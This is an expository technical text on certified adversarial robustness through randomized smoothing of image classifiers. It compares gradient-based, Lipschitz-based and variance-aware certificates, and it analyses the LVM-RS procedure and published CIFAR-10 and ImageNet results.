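Another way to exclude the half-space is to measure more about the smoothed classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that considers every smoothed classifier consistent with a set of measurements at $x$. A perturbation is safe if it changes none of their predictions. Each further measurement removes candidates, so the safe region can only grow. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues uses a single measurement, the probability of the top class. Knowing every derivative of the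 smoothed scores at $x$ would determine the scores everywhere, because a Gaussian average equals its Taylor series. The safe region would then be exact, at least for inputs whose top class keeps more than half the probability.

In practice, the gradient is the only derivative that can be measured. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derived the same gradient-based certificate at about the same time in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*. Among classifiers with the same top-class probability, a half-space has the largest smoothed gradient, so a smaller measured gradient rules it out. The worst case is then a slab, in which the top class lies between two parallel boundaries. The interval from $-1$ to 1 with $\sigma = 1$ is such a slab, and the gradient at its centre is zero. Using that gradient raises the certified radius there from 0.48 to 0.93, which is the true distance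 to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary.

Few inputs gain as much. The gradient can be zero even when errors lie in only two regions, on opposite sides of $x$, because their contributions cancel. An attacker who moves towards one region still faces half of the total error probability, so the radius cannot exceed the probit radius for a class with half the error probability. At a class probability of 0.99, this limit is $2.58\sigma$, compared with $2.33\sigma$ without the gradient, a gain of at most 11%. Levine and colleagues call this a negative result. Because their certificate is tight, no other certificate that uses only the class probability and gradient norm can improve on it.

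Estimating the gradient also takes many samples. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that the whole vector would require about 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which both groups found ways to estimate with fewer samples. Even so, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gains on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels until they used 10 million samples. They then replaced the gradient with a measurement that needs fewer samples, called dipole smoothing, which evaluates the base classifier at both $x + \varepsilon$ and $x - \varepsilon$. Errors at two opposite points cannot both help an attack in a single direction, so the certificate can give such pairs less weight. With a million samples, dipole smoothing brought modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for images whose radii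 were already small.

Mohapatra and colleagues likewise found only marginal L2 gains on CIFAR-10 with 200,000 samples. They gained much more when they measured perturbations by the L1 norm, the sum of absolute changes, or allowed changes only in the red channel. The difference arises because knowing the gradient extends the safe region most in the direction in which the top score rises and least in the opposite direction, and the L2 radius depends entirely on the worst direction. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) instead takes its extra information from the base classifier's behaviour under a second noise distribution.

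All of these methods treat the base classifier as a black box and use samples to learn more about it. A Lipschitz constant comes from the network's construction and requires no samples, but it restricts the choice of architecture. Levine and colleagues considered using Lipschitz-constrained base classifiers to estimate gradients and dismissed the idea because it "would defeat the purpose of using randomized smoothing in the first place". Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much larger the radius becomes.

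### A slope bound that uses both constants

In 2023, Delattre and colleagues bounded the slope of a smoothed score when the base score is Lipschitz. Let the base score $h$ take values between 0 and $r$ and have Lipschitz constant $L$. For ordinary probabilities, $r = 1$, but a suitable simplex map can give other values.

Choose a unit direction $u$ and let $z = u\cdot\varepsilon$ be the component of the noise along it. Pair each noise vector $\varepsilon$ with its mirror image $\varepsilon'$, which has the opposite component along $u$ and is otherwise the same. Both are equally likely, so the gradient formula for Gaussian averages becomes

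$$u\cdot\nabla\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[z\,\big(h(x+\varepsilon) - h(x+\varepsilon')\big)\Big].$$

Two limits apply to the difference in brackets. It cannot exceed $r$, because of the range of the score. And since the two points are $2|z|$ apart, it cannot exceed $2L|z|$ either. Putting the smaller limit into the expectation and integrating gives

$$\|\nabla\bar h(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r|z|,\; 2Lz^2\big)\Big] \;=\; L\,\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{r}{2\sqrt{2}\,L\sigma}\Big).$$

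Here erf is the error function; $\operatorname{erf}(a/\sqrt2)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies within $a$ of zero.

A ramp-shaped base score attains the bound. It is 0 up to a certain point along $u$, rises at rate $L$ over a distance $r/L$, and stays at $r$ from then on, with $x$ at the midpoint of the rise. The slope of the smoothed score at $x$ is the average slope of the base score over the noisy copies of $x$. The base score's slope is $L$ for copies that land on the rise and 0 for the rest, so the bound is $L$ times the probability that a copy lands on the rise.

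If the noise is small compared with the width of the ramp, nearly every copy lands on the climb and the bound approaches $L$. Smoothing then adds nothing to the Lipschitz constant. If the noise is large, few copies land on it, and the bound approaches

$$\frac{r}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

the constant that smoothing gives to any base score with this range. The joint bound always lies below both limits. The difference is largest where the two limits are equal, at

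$$\sigma^* = \frac{r}{L\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The error function is then $\operatorname{erf}(\sqrt\pi/2) \approx 0.79$, so the joint constant is 21% smaller than either separate constant. The same margin therefore certifies a linear radius 1.266 times as large. Delattre and colleagues report a gain of about 26%.

The gain from combining the two effects is largest at $\sigma^*$ and fades quickly on either side. At half that noise level, the joint constant is only 1% below $L$, and at twice that level, it is 6% below the smoothing constant. This does not necessarily make $\sigma^*$ the best noise level overall, because more noise always lowers the joint constant but also shrinks the margins, and the radius depends on both.

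The margin certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector. Two vectors of non-negative scores with sum $r$ can be up to $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart, whereas two single scores can differ by at most $r$. The mirror argument then gives the bound $L\,\operatorname{erf}(r/(2L\sigma))$, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the vector. The best noise level is $r/(L\sqrt\pi)$, and the reduction is again 21%.

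### A test on a 5-Lipschitz network

Delattre and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with a small network whose construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 5. They trained it on images with added noise at $\sigma = 0.4$, then smoothed it at a noise level of 0.34, the best level for their choice of $r = 3$. They drew 10,000 samples for each image with a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy at six radii.

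| Certificate | r = 0.14 | r = 0.19 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.28 | r = 0.42 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound alone | 40% | 33.57% | 27.18% | 24.59% | 13.65% | 9.15% |
| Smoothing alone, linear radius | 47.9% | 31.99% | 28.17% | 27.86% | 6.42% | 0% |
| Joint bound, linear radius | 52.56% | 46.17% | 39.09% | 35.08% | 21.9% | 13.53% |

At radius 0.25, the joint bound certifies 39.09% of the images, about 11 percentage points more than either method alone. The Lipschitz certificate took 0.004 seconds per image, while the two smoothed certificates took 0.9 seconds. The smoothed certificates are also probabilistic, because a proven Lipschitz constant does not remove the sampling error in the averaged scores.

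At the chosen noise level the smoothing constant is also 5, so the smoothed rows differ only in the divisor of the averaged margin, which is 5 for smoothing alone and 3.95 for the joint certificate. Every image's joint radius should therefore be 1.266 times its smoothing radius, and the joint accuracy at radius 0.25 should equal the smoothing accuracy at about 0.197. Since accuracy cannot rise with the radius, the smoothing accuracy at 0.19 should be at least 39.09%, the joint accuracy at 0.25, but the printed value is 31.99%. All the other entries fit the relation, so this one is probably a misprint or comes from a run with different settings.

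All three rows use the linear radius, which matters more than the odd entry. The comparison omits the probit radius, which is the certificate normally used with smoothing and is never smaller than smoothing's linear radius. With $r = 3$ and a constant of 5, the linear radius cannot exceed $3/(5\sqrt2)$, or 0.42, even for an image on which every noisy copy gets the full score, which explains the zero in the last column. The joint bound raises this limit to 0.54. The probit radius, computed after dividing the scores by 3, is limited only by sampling error.

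For an image with two competing classes that hold 90% and 10% of the total score, smoothing's linear radius is 0.34, while the joint linear radius and the standard probit radius are both 0.43. For images with clearer winners, the probit radius is the largest of the three. The experiment therefore supports the joint bound as an improvement on the linear certificates, but it does not show that the joint linear radius would beat smoothing's standard probit radius on the same network.

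### The steepest Lipschitz base with a given average

Like any linear certificate, the joint bound applies the steepest possible slope to the whole path. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues corrected this by finding the steepest slope the smoothed score can have at the input $x$ when the base score, now ranging from 0 to 1, has Lipschitz constant $L$ and a given average $p$ at $x$. The base score that attains this slope is again a ramp, shifted so that its average at $x$ is $p$, just as the half-space shifts when the base score may be any measurable function.

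They prove it with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from optimal control, but the argument for the half-space also works with a small change. First average the base score over all directions perpendicular to $u$. The result, $g$, depends only on the position along $u$, stays between 0 and 1, and still has Lipschitz constant at most $L$. Let $k$ be the ramp with the same average $p$. Before the climb starts, $k$ is 0, so $k - g$ cannot be positive. After the climb ends, $k$ is 1, so $k - g$ cannot be negative. During the climb $k$ rises at the full rate $L$, which $g$ cannot exceed, so $k - g$ never decreases. The difference therefore changes sign only once. Let $Z$ be the position along $u$ in units of $\sigma$, and let $c$ be the point where the sign changes. Both scores have the same average, so

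$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(k-g)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-c)(k-g)\big] \ge 0,$$

and no permitted score is steeper at $x$ than the ramp.

Measure positions along $u$ from $x$, and let the climb run from $s_0$ to $s_0 + 1/L$. The slope is $L$ times the probability of landing on the climb:

$$\|\nabla\bar h(x)\|_2 \le L\left[\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s_0 + 1/L}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\!\Big(\frac{s_0}{\sigma}\Big)\right], \qquad p = 1 - L\int_{s_0}^{s_0+1/L}\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{\sigma}\Big)\,ds.$$

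The second equation determines $s_0$ from $p$ and must be solved numerically. Dividing the slope by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ gives a bound on the slope of the probit, and this bound is always below the usual $1/\sigma$. Delattre and colleagues use the largest value of this bound over a ball around $x$ as the probit's local Lipschitz constant, then divide the probit by that constant.

Following the worst case outward from $x$ gives a slightly larger radius. The same ramp is the steepest base score at every value of $p$, apart from its position, so the smoothed score can fall no faster than a smoothed ramp does. By symmetry, a smoothed ramp equals one half exactly when the input is at the midpoint of the climb. For two classes, the certified radius is therefore the distance from $x$ to the midpoint of the ramp that gives $p$ at $x$. In formulas,

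$$R = K^{-1}(p), \qquad K(t) = L\int_{t-1/(2L)}^{t+1/(2L)}\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{\sigma}\Big)\,ds.$$

With more classes, the radius is half the difference between $K^{-1}(p_A)$ and $K^{-1}(p_B)$, provided $L$ bounds the slope of both scores. As $L$ grows, $K(t)$ approaches $\Phi(t/\sigma)$ and the radius approaches the standard probit radius. For two classes the result is tight, because a classifier whose scores are the ramp and one minus the ramp reaches a tie at exactly this distance.

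The function $K$ is also the cumulative distribution function of the sum of the Gaussian noise and an independent uniform variable on an interval of width $1/L$. A Lipschitz constant of $L$ therefore has the same effect on the certificate as extra uniform noise of width $1/L$ along the direction of attack, but it doesn't hide any of the image as real noise would.

### The four radii compared

Suppose there are two classes whose scores each have Lipschitz constant 2, and the average score of the top class is known to be exactly 0.9. The smoothing noise is $\sigma = 0.2$, almost exactly the best level of 0.1995.

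Smoothing alone limits the slope of each smoothed score to $0.399/0.2$, or 1.995. The score must fall by 0.4 to reach one half, so the linear radius is 0.20. The base classifier's Lipschitz constant of 2 alone also gives 0.20. The joint constant is $2 \times 0.789 = 1.577$, which raises the linear radius to 0.25. The standard probit radius is $0.2 \times 1.2816$, or 0.26, so the joint linear bound has no advantage over ordinary smoothing at this score.

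The ramp that gives an average of 0.9 at $x$ has its midpoint 0.319 away. Its sloped part is 0.5 wide, so it ends 0.069 before $x$. About 36% of the noisy copies land on the sloped part, which makes the slope of the average at $x$ about 0.73 per unit of distance. A half-space with the same average would give a slope of 0.88. The certified radius is 0.32, about a quarter more than the standard one.

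The table repeats the calculation for a less certain and a more certain input.

| Average score of the top class | Linear, smoothing alone | Linear, joint | Standard probit | Ramp bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.132 |
| 0.90 | 0.201 | 0.254 | 0.256 | 0.319 |
| 0.99 | 0.246 | 0.311 | 0.465 | 0.564 |

At a score of 0.70, the joint linear radius is well above the standard probit radius and almost as large as the ramp bound. The score has nearly its steepest slope close to one half, so assuming that slope everywhere shrinks the radius only slightly. At 0.99, the joint linear radius is far too small. Near this noise level, the joint linear bound and the standard probit radius are about equal at a score of 0.90, and the ramp bound is larger than both at every score.

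The relative gain over the standard probit radius falls from 26% at 0.70 to 21% at 0.99, while the absolute gain grows from 0.03 to 0.10. The absolute gain can never exceed half the width of the ramp, $1/(2L)$, which is 0.25 here. With $L = 20$ and the same noise, the ramp is only 0.05 wide, and the ramp bound exceeds the standard radius by less than 1%. The Lipschitz constant therefore changes the certificate noticeably only when it is about $1/\sigma$ or less.

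The published theorem gives slightly smaller radii than the last column. At a score of 0.9, the probit can change at a rate of at most 4.14, compared with 5 for an arbitrary base classifier, and dividing 1.2816 by 4.14 gives a radius of 0.31. But a ball around $x$ also contains points with higher scores, where the permitted rate is closer to 5. If the ball is as large as the radius to certify, the result is 0.29, still well above the 0.26 for an arbitrary base classifier.

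### When the two classes have different constants

For more than two classes, Delattre and colleagues print a radius that treats each class separately and takes the average. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the probits of the top two average scores, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be upper bounds on how fast each probit can change. Their formula is

$$R_{\text{printed}} = \frac12\left(\frac{G_1}{L_1} - \frac{G_2}{L_2}\right).$$

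A direct argument gives a different expression. After a perturbation of length $R$, the leader's probit is at least $G_1 - L_1R$ and the rival's is at most $G_2 + L_2R$. The leader stays ahead as long as

$$R < \frac{G_1 - G_2}{L_1 + L_2}.$$

The printed and pairwise radii are equal when $L_1 = L_2$, as in standard smoothing, where both constants are $1/\sigma$. In general, the printed radius minus the pairwise one has the same sign as $(L_2 - L_1)(G_1L_2 + G_2L_1)$, which can be positive, so the printed radius can be larger.

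Suppose the top class has an average score of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30, so their probits are $G_1 = 0.253$ and $G_2 = -0.524$, and let $L_1 = 5$ and $L_2 = 2.5$. The printed formula gives a radius of 0.130, while the pairwise bound gives 0.104. At a distance of 0.12, which is inside the printed radius, these constants allow the top class's probit to fall to $-0.35$ and the runner-up's to rise to $-0.22$. The runner-up could then overtake the top class, so the printed radius is not a certificate here.

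When the leader's score is above one half, the printed radius is too large if the runner-up has the smaller constant, as here, or if the runner-up's constant is so much larger that $L_2/L_1$ exceeds $|G_2|/G_1$. Neither happens in the example with $L = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ if both classes share the same $L$. The ramp bound on the probit's slope then grows with distance from one half: it is 3.95 at 0.5, 3.99 at 0.7, 4.14 at 0.9 and 4.38 at 0.99. The two scores cannot sum to more than 1, so the runner-up's is at least as far from one half as the leader's, and its constant is at least as large. The slope bound also grows proportionally more slowly than the probit, so $L_2/L_1$ never exceeds $|G_2|/G_1$. This guarantee is lost if each class has its own $L$, especially if those values are estimated. The pairwise formula is equally easy to compute and is valid in every case.

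### Estimated constants on CIFAR-10

Delattre and colleagues wanted to explain why smoothed classifiers withstand attacks at distances well beyond their certified radii. They trained the Lipschitz-controlled network LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ and smoothed it at $\sigma = 0.12$. On 1,000 test images, they compared the accuracy certified by the standard two-class radius, the accuracy computed from the printed Lipschitz-adjusted radius, and the accuracy under a projected gradient attack. The Lipschitz-adjusted curve lay between the other two.

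The adjusted curve is not certified accuracy, because Delattre and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant by search, which does not give a proven upper bound. They also set the radius of the ball to zero, so the slope of the probit at $x$ replaces its largest slope nearby. They describe the results as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not an exact guarantee. The attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so a stronger one might lower the curve for accuracy under attack.

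The estimated constant is the more serious of the two shortcuts. With a proven constant and a top score above one half, the zero-radius ball would do little harm, since in the worked example the ramp bound on the probit's slope falls as the score approaches one half. The estimate also comes from the wrong region. The theorem averages over noisy copies of the image and needs a limit on the slope where those copies land, but Delattre and colleagues looked for steep directions within 0.15 of each test image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.12$ has a typical length of about 6.7, so practically no noisy copy lands inside the searched ball.

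The measurements show how training with noise changes a network. The table compares the local estimates with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Noise level in training | Local estimate | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 |
| LiResNet | 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | $2.34 \times 10^{10}$ |
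| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | $1.03 \times 10^{12}$ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | $3.19 \times 10^{12}$ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.50 | 19 | $9.71 \times 10^{9}$ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.00 | 3.8 | $1.32 \times 10^{11}$ |

Training with noise lowers the local estimate in both networks. For ResNet-110, an ordinary residual network with 110 layers, the product bound stays near or above $10^{10}$ and shows no trend. At a training noise of 0.5, the local estimate is 19, but the provable product bound is about $10^{10}$, which is too large to be useful in a joint certificate. Even if 19 were a proven global constant, the ramp would be 0.05 wide, and the radius would grow by only about 0.05% at a smoothing level of 0.5. An ordinary network that classifies noisy images well is therefore still too steep for its Lipschitz constant to improve the certificate much.

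For LiResNet, the product bound is close to the estimate and is a true upper bound if its layer norms are accurate. Delattre and colleagues illustrated their radii with an estimated constant of 4 at a smoothing level of 0.12, which gives a gain of about 18% over the standard radius for scores near one half. Softmax does not stretch distances, so the product bound of 6 for the network trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ also holds for its softmax scores. Using 6 instead of 4 reduces the gain to about 8%, but the radius would then be a real certificate, subject only to the usual sampling error.

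## How the Lipschitz constant, sampling variance and margin trade off

The radii compared so far treat the average scores as exact, but a program has to estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. To cover the sampling error, it must lower the estimate for the top class and raise the one for its rival. This correction depends on the variance of the base score, which measures how much the score differs between noisy copies. In 2023, Delattre and colleagues argued that a small Lipschitz constant helps both by limiting the slope of the smoothed score and by keeping the variance low, since a score that changes slowly with the input cannot differ much between noisy copies.

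### How a Lipschitz constant limits the variance

The argument rests on the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. For a differentiable score $h$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of level $\sigma$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\big] \le \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla h(x+\varepsilon)\|_2^2\Big].$$

In one dimension, a short proof expands $h$ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian noise. If $a_k$ is the coefficient of the normalized polynomial of degree $k$, the variance is the sum of $a_k^2$ over all $k \ge 1$, while the right-hand side is the sum of $k\,a_k^2$. A linear score has only the $k=1$ term besides its constant, so it attains equality. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its gradient is nowhere longer than $L$, and the inequality gives the corollary

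$$\operatorname{Var}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\big] \le \sigma^2L^2.$$

This corollary is rarely informative. Any score between 0 and 1 with average $p$ has variance at most $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 1/4. The corollary can improve on that limit only if $\sigma L$ is below 1/2, or below 0.1 when $p = 0.99$. For a LiResNet with a product bound of 6, smoothed at $\sigma = 0.12$, it gives a variance bound of 0.52. For the 5-Lipschitz network in the earlier CIFAR-10 test, it gives 2.89, but the scores ranged from 0 to 3, which already limits the variance to 2.25.

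The inequality itself can give a tighter bound than the corollary because it uses the average squared gradient at the noisy copies, and a network that is steep in places may still be flat at nearly all of them. For the ramp in the worked example, with $L = 2$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and an average score of 0.9, the corollary gives an upper bound of 0.16 on the variance. This is looser than the bound of 0.09 that follows from the average score alone. But only about 36% of the noisy copies land on the sloped part, so the average squared gradient is 1.46 instead of 4, and the inequality lowers the bound to 0.058. The ramp's actual variance is 0.034.

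The inequality also averages the gradient over the region where noisy copies land, whereas the local Lipschitz constants are measured close to the test images. This helps explain why training with noise, or denoising the input before classifying it, lowers the variance, since both make the score flatter in that region. However, nobody can compute the average gradient exactly for a neural network, so the inequality can't prove that the variance is low. Certification therefore requires measuring the variance from the samples.

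### Error bounds with and without the variance

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to votes. Soft scores need a different bound, as *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) points out. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the average over $n$ copies exceeds the true average by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

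with probability at most $\alpha$. The formula ignores the variance. A related inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise gives $\sigma L\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)/n}$, which is smaller than Hoeffding's error only if $\sigma L$ is below 1/2, the same threshold as before.

Delattre and colleagues instead use the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil, in which $S$ is the variance measured in the sample:

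$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2S\log(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\log(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $S = 0.01$, the two terms are 0.0039 and 0.0018, for a total of about 0.006. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.019. The table shows how this difference affects the one-class radius when the observed average is 0.98.

| Scores and error bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|
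| Exact average | 2.05σ |
| Soft scores, Hoeffding | 1.77σ |
| Soft scores with variance 0.01, Bernstein | 1.95σ |
| Votes (variance 0.0196), Bernstein | 1.92σ |
| Votes, Clopper–Pearson | 1.96σ |

Bernstein recovers most of what Hoeffding loses, but votes with Clopper–Pearson still do slightly better here, even though their variance is almost twice that of the soft scores. To match the votes at the same average, the soft scores would need a variance of about 0.006, less than a third of the votes' variance. They would need a variance this low because the second Bernstein term remains even when the variance is zero. At $n = 10{,}000$, that term limits the certified radius to $2.92\sigma$, while Clopper–Pearson allows up to $3.20\sigma$.

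### Turning raw scores into weights

The variance also depends on the simplex map, which turns the network's raw scores into non-negative weights before averaging. Suppose a noisy copy of an image has raw scores of 1.6 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox".

| Simplex map | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
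| Sparsemax | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Hardmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which shrinks the margin. Sparsemax picks the valid weight vector closest to the raw scores. It subtracts the same number from every score, here 0.8, which keeps the lead at 0.6, and replaces negative results with zero. Hardmax gives all the weight to the highest score, which is the ordinary vote.

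A network with Lipschitz constant $L$ keeps that constant after softmax or sparsemax, but not after hardmax. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature $t$ before softmax or sparsemax multiplies the guaranteed Lipschitz constant by $1/t$. Lowering $t$ widens the margins but raises this constant, and both functions approach hardmax as $t$ approaches zero.

Choosing the total mass $r$ of the weights involves a similar trade-off. With $r = 3$, sparsemax turns the scores above into weights of 1.67, 1.07 and 0.27. The margin is still 0.6, but the range of possible scores has tripled, and so has the bound that smoothing gives on their slope. For a noisy copy with a raw lead of 5, the larger mass would raise the margin from 1 to 3. A larger mass therefore helps only if the raw leads are usually greater than the smaller mass.

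A map that widens margins tends to increase the variance. If the weight of a class is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6 across noisy copies of an input, its variance is 0.0033. Hardmax maps this weight to 0 or 1 with equal probability, which raises the variance to 0.25.

Lowering the variance helps little if it also shrinks the margin. Suppose there are two classes, and the weight of class A is 0.6 on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest. Its average is 0.58 and its variance is 0.0036. With 10,000 copies, the Bernstein bound gives a certified radius of $0.19\sigma$, close to the $0.20\sigma$ that the exact average would give. If each copy instead votes for the class with the higher weight, the average for class A is 0.9 and the variance is 25 times as large. Sampling error then reduces the radius by more, from $1.28\sigma$ to $1.23\sigma$, but the result is still over six times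 the radius from the soft scores.

A soft map gives a larger certified radius than votes when the network's correct predictions have high confidence and its wrong ones have low confidence. If A's weight is 1 on the 90% of copies that the network classifies as A and 0.4 on the others, its average is 0.94 and the certified radius is $1.48\sigma$. Most of the gain over votes comes from the higher average, since with exact averages the radius would be $1.55\sigma$ for the soft map and $1.28\sigma$ for votes.

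### The LVM-RS procedure and its results

The best map thus depends on how the network behaves around a particular image. Delattre and colleagues' procedure, Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing (LVM-RS), searches for it separately at each input:

1. Run the network on $n_0$ noisy copies and store the raw scores. Do the same for a fresh set of $n$ copies.
2. Apply softmax, sparsemax and hardmax to the first set, each at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50. For every combination, average the weights, correct them for sampling error with the Bernstein bound and compute the two-class probit radius.
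3. Keep the map and temperature with the largest radius.
4. Apply this combination to the second set, correct the averages again, and return the winning class with its radius.

As in the standard procedure, the fresh second set prevents lucky draws from inflating the certificate. The search adds little time because it reuses stored scores instead of running the network again. Average time per image rose from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds on ImageNet.

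Delattre and colleagues tested LVM-RS on a model from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues' *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). This model removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to denoise, and passes the result to a vision transformer. The baseline in the table applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to the same model's votes. Both methods used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image.

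| Data set | Noise level σ | Radius | Baseline | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 77.47% | 79.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0 | 74.11% | 79.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 29.91% | 32.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 39.15% | 51.23% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.5 | 69.57% | 69.84% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.5 | 49.05% | 55.56% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 2.0 | 25.53% | 27.43% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 3.0 | 14.01% | 14.31% |

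The gains are largest at high noise and small radii. They shrink when each method uses its best noise level at each radius, which is the usual way to compare certified accuracies. With this comparison, LVM-RS gains 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 1.0.

The last ImageNet entry does not fit the printed algorithm. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma = 1$, the Bernstein bound cannot certify a radius above 2.92, so certified accuracy at 3.0 should be zero. A Clopper–Pearson bound for images where hardmax wins the search would explain the nonzero entry, but the algorithm does not include one.

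### How much of the gain comes from lower variance

LVM-RS differs from standard smoothing in its treatment of variance and in its use of the two-class radius formula. Most earlier work uses the one-class form, which certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the votes. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) notes that this leaves a gap between a smoothed classifier's accuracy and its certified accuracy near radius zero. The two-class form narrows this gap, mostly at high noise, where the votes spread over more classes.

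Lower variance can explain only a small part of the CIFAR-10 gains. When the top class receives about half of 100,000 votes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is only 0.005 below the observed share. Removing all sampling error would therefore let the one-class form certify only the additional images whose top class has between 50% and 50.5% of the votes. Those images are unlikely to account for a gain of 5.7 points at radius zero.

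The same holds at radius 1.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$, where removing all sampling error would lengthen a one-class radius by about 0.013. The baseline loses about 36 points of certified accuracy per unit of radius in this range, so the longer radius would add about half a point, compared with a reported gain of 2.44. On ImageNet, with a tenth of the samples, sampling error has a larger effect, and lower variance could account for at most about 1.2 of the 1.9 points gained at radius 2.0.

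The rest must come from the two-class formula and from the soft maps, which change the averages. Delattre and colleagues do not separate these two effects, because they report no results for votes with the two-class radius. It is also unclear which radius the baseline used. They state that they computed the certified accuracies with the two-class radius, but a single Clopper–Pearson bound on the winner normally goes with the one-class form. If the baseline already used the two-class radius, nearly all of the remaining gain would come from the soft maps.

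Two further comparisons suggest that the choice of formula matters a great deal. On a sample of ImageNet images, Delattre and colleagues found no difference between the two forms at $\sigma = 0.25$. At 0.5, the one-class radius was less than half the two-class radius, and at 0.6 it was zero. The printed radii cannot be right, since they reach 5.89 at $\sigma = 0.25$, many times what 10,000 samples allow, but the formulas do predict this pattern. In their 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues compared the two forms using only votes, which excludes any effect of soft maps. The two-class form again certified more images at high noise, while the one-class form did better at low noise.

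### Settings chosen for each input

A smoothing certificate applies to one fixed smoothed classifier. LVM-RS chooses among many, and Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on the input. Their guarantee is for the classifier chosen at $x$, which keeps its prediction throughout the certified ball. But a user who receives a perturbed image $x'$ runs the whole procedure again, and the search may choose a different classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

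The prediction can change inside the certified ball. For example, suppose a flat boundary at distance $0.67\sigma$ from $x$ separates two classes, A and B. On the same side as $x$, the network assigns softmax weights of 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B. On the far side, it assigns a weight of 1 to B. A noisy copy of $x$ lands on the near side 75% of the time.

- At $x$, hardmax gives A an average of 0.75 and a radius of $0.67\sigma$. Softmax gives A only 0.41, so B wins with a radius of $0.22\sigma$. The procedure chooses hardmax and certifies A up to $0.67\sigma$.
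- At a point $0.42\sigma$ closer to the boundary, A has 60% of the votes, and the hardmax radius is $0.25\sigma$. Softmax now gives B an average of 0.67 and a radius of $0.44\sigma$. The procedure chooses softmax and returns B.

The other temperatures and sparsemax do not change either outcome. A larger sample would not change them either, because the example uses exact averages. Delattre and colleagues did not measure how often the choice changes between nearby images. The LVM-RS figures therefore measure how many images have a smoothed classifier with the stated radius, not the certified accuracy of the whole program.

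A simple remedy is to choose one map and one temperature using separate images and keep them for the whole test set. The certificate then covers the deployed program, but some of the gain is lost. Alternatively, one could prove that the choice stays the same throughout the ball. The selection rule is a classifier whose classes are the settings, so smoothing it would give a radius within which the setting cannot change. The program could then report the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the prediction.

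The same problem arises for methods that adapt the noise level to the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a network to select this level, using certified radii estimated at several candidate levels as training data. On CIFAR-10, estimating these radii with 1,000 or 10,000 noisy copies per candidate instead of 100 made little difference. Even if the network selects good levels, the smoothing certificate holds only where the selected level provably stays constant.

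### Dividing the failure probability among the classes

The simplest way to compute the two-class radius is to bound every class and split $\alpha$ equally among the bounds (the Bonferroni correction). On ImageNet, this reduces $\alpha$ from 0.001 to $10^{-6}$ per class, which lowers the largest possible radius at 10,000 samples from $3.20\sigma$ to $2.99\sigma$.

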